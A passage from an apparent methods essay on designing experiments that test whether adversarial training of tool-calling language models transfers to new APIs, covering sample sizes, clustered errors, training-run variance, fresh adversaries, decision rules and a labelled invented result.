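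The 15% is a reasonable assumption. Zhou and colleagues compared two 3B models on misleading metadata, and the published interval for the 4.2-point gain implies that the models' results differed on about 12% of items. Those models scored only around 20%, and models that score closer to 60% can differ on more items. A small pilot can measure the real figure.

The rate at which two models disagree can vary widely. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a lower limit equal to the difference between their accuracies, p₁ and p₂, and an upper limit of p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, which applies when their answers are unrelated. For accuracies of 60% and 62%, the upper limit is 48%, and detecting the 2-point difference would then take about 9,300 items. Testing both models on the same items therefore reduces the number needed by about two thirds if they disagree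 on 15% of them.

### Several items for each API

The formula treats every item as independent, but ten requests for the same API aren't. If one model misreads a parameter description, it may get all ten wrong. Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, which add up how similar the results are within each group. When every group has m items and the correlation within a group is ρ, the calculation reduces to multiplying the number of items by

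1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten items per API and a correlation of 0.1, the number of items grows by a factor of 1.9. It rises from 2,940 to about 5,600, on 560 APIs. For the 5-point test, it rises from 470 to about 890, on 89 APIs.

The correlation is between differences in the two models' results, so an API that only the first model can use correctly raises it, while an API that is equally hard for both models does not.

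Writing more requests for the same APIs soon stops helping:

| Items per API | APIs needed | Total items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,940 | 2,940 |
| 5 | 820 | 4,100 |
| 10 | 560 | 5,600 |
| 20 | 430 | 8,500 |

Even with unlimited items for each API, the test would need at least 294 APIs. A benchmark with 12 tools, like OpenAgent, therefore can't show whether there is a 2-point gain on new APIs in general.

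Rewordings of one request may be more alike than different requests for the same API. Miller gives standard errors for a mathematics test that has 250 questions, each in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same question. That is for one model's scores, and the correlation for differences between two models' scores is probably lower. But assuming a correlation of 0.1 could still be optimistic for a phrasing test, so the pilot should measure it.

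These numbers apply to the main comparison. A single cell has 1,400 items, five for each of 280 APIs, and the smallest detectable difference within it is about 3.4 points.

If every item used a different API, the experimenter could analyse the results with McNemar's test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the ordinary and "mid-p" versions detect real differences more often than the exact conditional version or the one with a continuity correction. If several items shared an API, all four versions would make the results look more certain than they are, so clustered standard errors would be the better choice. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

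### Why each arm needs several training runs

A test of 5,600 items can show that one trained model outperforms another, but the difference may come from the random seed rather than the training method. The seed affects the order of the examples, the model's sampled answers and, in the adversarial arms, which weaknesses the adversary finds first.

The scores of *TOUMAII*'s eight models suggest a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If two equally good methods were compared using one model each, and runs varied that much, an analysis that counted only the uncertainty from test items would find a significant difference about 25% of the time, instead of 5%. If one method were 2 points better, an analysis that also counted the variation between runs would detect the difference only about 37% of the time.

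With five runs in each arm, the chance of detecting the 2-point gain rises to about two thirds. Raising it back to 80% requires more runs, more items or both. The experimenter should average each item's result over the runs before comparing arms, because counting five runs of 5,600 items as 28,000 independent results would exaggerate the precision.

An experiment may need more training runs with adversarial data than with ordinary data, because scores can vary more between runs. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT ten times on questions that had fooled it, its scores on ordinary questions had a standard deviation of 10.0 points, compared with 0.5 after training on ordinary questions. For RoBERTa the two figures were 1.5 and 0.5, so the size of the difference depends heavily on the model.

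*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any significant result is a false alarm. A training experiment can apply the same test to two runs of the same arm. If false alarms are common, the standard errors are too small.

### New adversaries for the finished models

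Two further tests show whether the model learned only to handle the adversary it trained against. The first trains a new adversary against the finished model, starting from the same initial weights as the original adversary but with a different random seed.

Vinitsky and colleagues found that robots trained against one adversary were easy for new adversaries to exploit, while robots trained against several were not. They explain this with a robot that walks east in a strong wind. If the adversary always makes the wind blow from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and a wind from the south can topple it. A tool-calling model could similarly learn to handle only vague dates if its adversary used nothing else.

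The new adversary will probably find some failures eventually, so the effort it needs is more informative than whether it succeeds. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) measured robustness by the number of training steps a new attacker needed to exploit the finished model. For tool calls, the experimenter could count the training steps until 20% of the new adversary's valid requests cause errors. If that takes 50 steps against the models from the frozen arm and 150 against those from the adapting arm, adversarial training has made new failures harder to find. A person has to check a sample of these failures, because wrong labels account for a larger share of them when the model is stronger.

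The second test uses an adversary from another model family. Guo and colleagues' adversary, judge and tool-calling models were all Qwen models, which may share patterns of wording and weaknesses. The new adversary trains against the untrained tool-calling model so that no arm has an advantage. It then writes one set of requests, which the models in every arm answer. The judge should also come from another family.

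This set should include every valid request, whether or not the untrained model failed it. Keeping only the failures would make the untrained model look worse than it is. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, BERT scored 0% on the questions chosen because they had fooled it, while another copy trained on about half as much of the same original data scored 8.4%.

A model can fail the first test and still work better for ordinary users, who don't search for its weaknesses. In that case the developer can claim a gain on new APIs, but not general robustness. If the model resists the first new adversary but not the one from another family, it has probably learned to handle one family's style of writing.

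### Decision rules

The experimenter should write down the decision rules before training, including the smallest gain worth having. The rules below set that gain at 2 percentage points and the largest acceptable loss at 3. "The difference" is the adapting arm's accuracy on new APIs minus the frozen arm's, with a 95% interval that accounts for variation across both test items and training runs.

| Result | Conclusion |
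|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 0, and the adapting arm also beats domain randomisation | Supports transfer due to training the adversary, if the losses are acceptable |
| The interval starts below 0 and ends below 2, although the model now resists its own adversary | Counts against useful transfer from training the adversary |
| The interval starts below 0 and ends above 2 | Undecided, and needs more items or runs |
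| The model is no better against its own adversary | Undecided, because there was no robustness to transfer |
| The difference is positive, but ordinary accuracy or correct refusals may have fallen by more than 3 points | Undecided until a rerun with a better mix of tasks |
| The frozen and adapting arms do equally well, and both beat more seed data | Supports transfer, but gives no reason to train the adversary |

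The last result can occur together with the second or third. The experiment should also be precise enough that a result against transfer is possible in practice. With a standard error of 1 point, the upper end of the interval falls below 2 only if the observed difference is about zero or negative. With a standard error of 3 points, the experiment could almost never count against transfer, so finding no difference would be very weak evidence against it.

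Showing that nothing was lost requires an interval that excludes a fall of more than 3 points, not just a non-significant fall.

### An invented result

Suppose five runs of each trained arm give these average scores, in percent. The transfer ratio is each arm's gain over the untrained model, divided by the 15-point gain from training that includes the target class.

| Arm | New APIs | Ordinary accuracy | Correct refusals | Transfer ratio (95% interval) |
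|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 | |
| More seed data | 53.0 | 66.0 | 78.0 | 0.20 (0.07 to 0.32) |
| Ordinary rewrites | 54.0 | 66.0 | 77.0 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.38) |
| Domain randomisation | 56.0 | 65.0 | 79.0 | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.51) |
| Frozen adversary | 56.5 | 66.0 | 76.0 | 0.43 (0.32 to 0.55) |
| Adapting adversary | 59.0 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 0.60 (0.49 to 0.72) |
| Target class included | 65.0 | 66.0 | 77.0 | 1 by definition |

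The intervals assume that the difference between any two arms has a standard error of 1 point. Write N for the gain without the target class and D for the gain with it. Both gains start from the same baseline, so an unusually low baseline score raises both, and with equal errors in all three scores their correlation is 0.5. The interval then contains every ratio R for which

|N − R × D| ≤ 1.96 × √(1 + R² − R)

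For the adapting adversary, N = 9 and D = 15, and this calculation, called Fieller's method, gives 0.49 to 0.72. In a real experiment the standard errors will differ, and it is easier to resample whole APIs and whole training runs many times, recalculating the ratio each time. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for simple averages but makes an exception for complicated estimators, and a ratio of two gains from clustered data is one.

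The adapting adversary leads the frozen one by 2.5 points (interval 0.5 to 4.5) and domain randomisation by 3.0 points (interval 1.0 to 5.0). So far, these results support transfer.

But the ratio of 0.60 includes the effect of ordinary practice. Using the seed-data arm as the baseline instead gives (59 − 53) ÷ (65 − 53) = 0.50, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.64. This is the ratio to compare with the 0.37 that Zhou and colleagues measured, because their baseline is similar. Using the frozen arm as the baseline gives 2.5 ÷ 8.5 = 0.29, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.49, so training the adversary closed somewhere between 7% and 49% of the remaining gap.

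The adapting arm refused correctly 5 points less often than the frozen arm (interval −7 to −3), so the result stays undecided under the rules despite the adapting arm's 2.5-point lead. Every item in the new-API test requires a call, so a model that had become more likely to call tools would score higher there without understanding them any better. The next step would be to add more unanswerable requests to every arm's training data and check whether the lead remains.

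### Model size

Guo and colleagues' adversary helped the three smaller models and made no difference to the largest, so one model size isn't enough to judge the method. The 3B model also comes from an older family than the others, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A cleaner design would use three sizes from one family, such as Qwen3's 0.6B, 4B and 8B models, with the same adversary and judge throughout.

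If the gain disappears at 8B, an additional arm that gives the 8B model a larger adversary can test whether the original adversary was too weak. If that makes no difference, a person can count the wrong labels among the 8B model's "failures" to test whether bad data is the cause. Each size also needs its own untrained and target-class arms, since a larger model usually starts with fewer errors to remove.

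Showing that the adversary helps one model size more than another takes more data than showing that it helps at all. If the errors at the two sizes are independent, the difference between the two gains has twice the variance of either gain, so detecting a 2-point difference takes about twice as many items and runs as detecting a 2-point gain at one size.

### What to keep on a small budget

Zhou and colleagues report that each training run of a 3B model took about 9.3 hours on a workstation with two GPUs. At that rate, five runs of each of the six trained arms would take almost 12 days, not counting time for the adversary. Adding an 8B model would need considerably more compute. Guo and colleagues used 16 GPUs to train theirs, compared with four for the 0.6B model.

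A small team should keep the frozen and adapting arms, with three runs of each, and also test the untrained model, which takes very little compute. At the same rate, the six runs would take a little over two days, plus the time to train the adversary. Domain randomisation is the next arm to add, because it needs little compute and may do just as well. Without the target-class arm, the team can't report the transfer ratio, but it can still report the gains in points.

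The test can shrink to about 890 items on 89 new APIs, all in real users' wording. With three runs per arm and the spread assumed above, it would detect a 5-point gain about three quarters of the time. It would usually miss a 2-point gain, and the team should state this limit before training.

Sampling several answers to each item is an easy way to gain precision if the model's answers vary. In one of Miller's examples, taking ten answers instead of one to each of 198 questions cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The extra answers reduce the noise from individual answers but can't make up for having too few APIs or training runs.

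The refusal test is worth keeping because a program can generate it from the same 890 items. Instead of fully training a new adversary, the team can have an untrained model from another family rewrite a few hundred held-out seeds. Someone should still read the resulting failures, which takes about a day for a few hundred requests.
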